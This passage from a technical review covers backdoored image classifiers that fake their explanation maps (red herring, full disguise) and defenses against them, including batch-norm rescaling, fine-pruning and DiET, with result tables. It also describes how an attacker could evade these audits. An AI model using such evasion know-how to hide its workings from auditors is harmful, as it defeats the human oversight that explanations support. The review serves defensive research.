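The projection also needs an accurate estimate of the manifold. If the defender estimates the direction as (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 1), the honest gradient becomes (0.45, 0.50) and the manipulated one (0.90, 1.00), twice as large. If the owner had multiplied the added term by 100 instead of 10, the manipulated gradient would be eleven times as large as the honest one. With more than one direction to project onto, such an error could also move credit between features. In practice, the manipulated model only needs to agree approximately with the original, and an owner who knows about the projection can exploit this. A change that hardly affects predictions can still have a large effect on the slope along the data, as with the function $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$.

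### Removing the settings that carry a backdoor

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, tried to find where a backdoor is located in an image classifier. They studied three kinds of backdoor, each triggered by a small pattern in the image. In "simple fooling", the trigger changes the attribution map but not the prediction. In a "red herring" attack, it changes both, so the false map distracts from the false prediction. In "full disguise", it changes the prediction while the map looks normal.

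Kadir and colleagues compared the weights of 36 attacked networks with those of the originals. Networks with batch normalization changed least in their main weights, so the researchers concluded that the batch-normalization layers had absorbed part of the attack. These layers rescale each channel of the signal with stored averages, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. When the network is in use, the defense discards the learned scale and shift and rescales each channel with the average and spread of the images being processed. It needs no retraining.

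The table shows results for the red herring attack on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Map error is the average squared difference from the original network's map. Accuracy is measured on images that carry the trigger.

| Data set and explainer | Map error, attacked | Map error, defended | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.03 | 10% | 75% |
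| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.04 | 10% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, Relevance-CAM | 0.30 | 0.02 | 10% | 85% |
| Traffic signs, plain gradient | 0.37 | 0.03 | 5% | 95% |
| Traffic signs, Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.02 | 5% | 95% |
| Traffic signs, Relevance-CAM | 0.35 | 0.02 | 1% | 94% |

In these tests, the share of triggered images that got the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to between 0% and 4%. The defense did worse against the other two manipulations of plain gradient maps. Under full disguise on traffic signs, the attack still succeeded on 57% of triggered images. Under simple fooling on the same data, the defense did more harm than the attack, cutting accuracy on triggered images from 80% to 10%. The defense also helped plain gradient maps much less when the attacker had optimized structural dissimilarity, a measure based on SSIM. In the red herring test on CIFAR-10, the error then fell only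 from 0.50 to 0.40.

Kadir and colleagues also trained networks with softplus, which did well in tests of input manipulation on tabular data. All three attacks still succeeded, and for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM the median rank correlation with the original map stayed below 0.3. This is expected, because a smooth network limits how far a small change to the input can move the map, but it doesn't limit what the supplier can train the network to do.

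An attacker who knows this defense could use a network without batch normalization. The red herring and full disguise attacks succeeded on every triggered image in such networks, and on 86% to 100% when the layers were present but their learned settings were frozen. Kadir and colleagues argue that avoiding these settings would reduce the network's accuracy on clean images and reveal the attack. That may be true for someone tampering with another person's network, but an owner can build one without these layers. Kadir and colleagues leave defenses for such networks to future work.

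The rescaling also makes each explanation depend on the other images processed with it. Kadir and colleagues found that groups of more than five images worked best, though even a single image gave low errors. An attacker could choose some of the images in a group, which their tests didn't cover.

Fine-pruning, an older defense against backdoors, alternates between removing parts of the network and retraining it on clean data so that the network stops responding to the trigger. Noppel and Wressnegger expected it to remove explanation backdoors too, though they were less sure about manipulations that leave predictions unchanged. Noppel reports on his own page (*Dr. Maximilian Noppel*) that it was the only defense his group evaluated that stopped one of the group's attacks. He adds that it requires a trusted clean data set, which the defender lacks.

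### Retraining the network to ignore what doesn't matter

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, take a suspect network and tune a copy of it until its explanation is easy to check. Their method, DiET (Distractor Erasure Tuning), looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough for the prediction. Let $f_b$ be the original network, $f_v$ the copy, and $m$ a mask that is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for the rest. Leaving out the weights on the terms, DiET minimizes

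$$\|m\|_1 + \|f_v(x) - f_v(x_m)\|_1 + \|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1, \qquad x_m = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot q$$

Here $x_m$ is the image with the discarded pixels replaced by a uniform color $q$. The first term keeps the mask small, the second makes the copy give the same output with and without the discarded pixels, and the third keeps the copy close to the original network. DiET alternates between improving the masks and tuning the copy, gradually shrinking the masks. The copy needs tuning because an ordinary network's output may change even when a patch of plain color covers nothing important.

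Bhalla and colleagues tested it on altered weights by training networks whose gradient maps pointed to the top left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. They used two sets of images for which the correct pixels to highlight were known. In one set, a digit lay on a colored background among smaller distracting digits. In the other, every "normal" chest X-ray carried a faint patch of noise, and the network relied entirely on that patch. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the correct ones, which is the number of pixels in both groups divided by the number in at least one. FullGrad is a gradient method that also uses the network's inner layers.

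| Explainer | Digits, ordinary network | Digits, altered network | X-rays, ordinary network | X-rays, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Plain gradient | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

DiET held up far better than the other methods. Bhalla and colleagues call it relatively invariant, which fits the results on the digits, but on the X-rays its share of correct pixels fell from about 90% to about 77%. The manipulation targeted only the plain gradient, yet it also made FullGrad useless on the X-rays and nearly ruined Grad-CAM on the digits. On the X-rays, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had found almost none of the correct pixels even before the manipulation.

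The tuned copies agreed with the altered networks on 99% of digits, all X-rays and 97% of celebrity photographs. But a DiET map describes the tuned copy, and two networks can agree on ordinary images while relying on different features. The proof that DiET's masks find the right pixels assumes an ideal classifier and data without redundant information, so it doesn't cover data where one feature exactly duplicates another.

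DiET needs the network and its training data, which outside auditors rarely have, though a smaller sample may be enough. On the digits, tuning with 1,500 unlabeled images that the original network had not trained on gave 93.7% accuracy with 95% of the pixels masked, compared with 96.6% using the full training set. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test a network built to fool DiET, such as one that recognizes the uniform color and responds to it differently.
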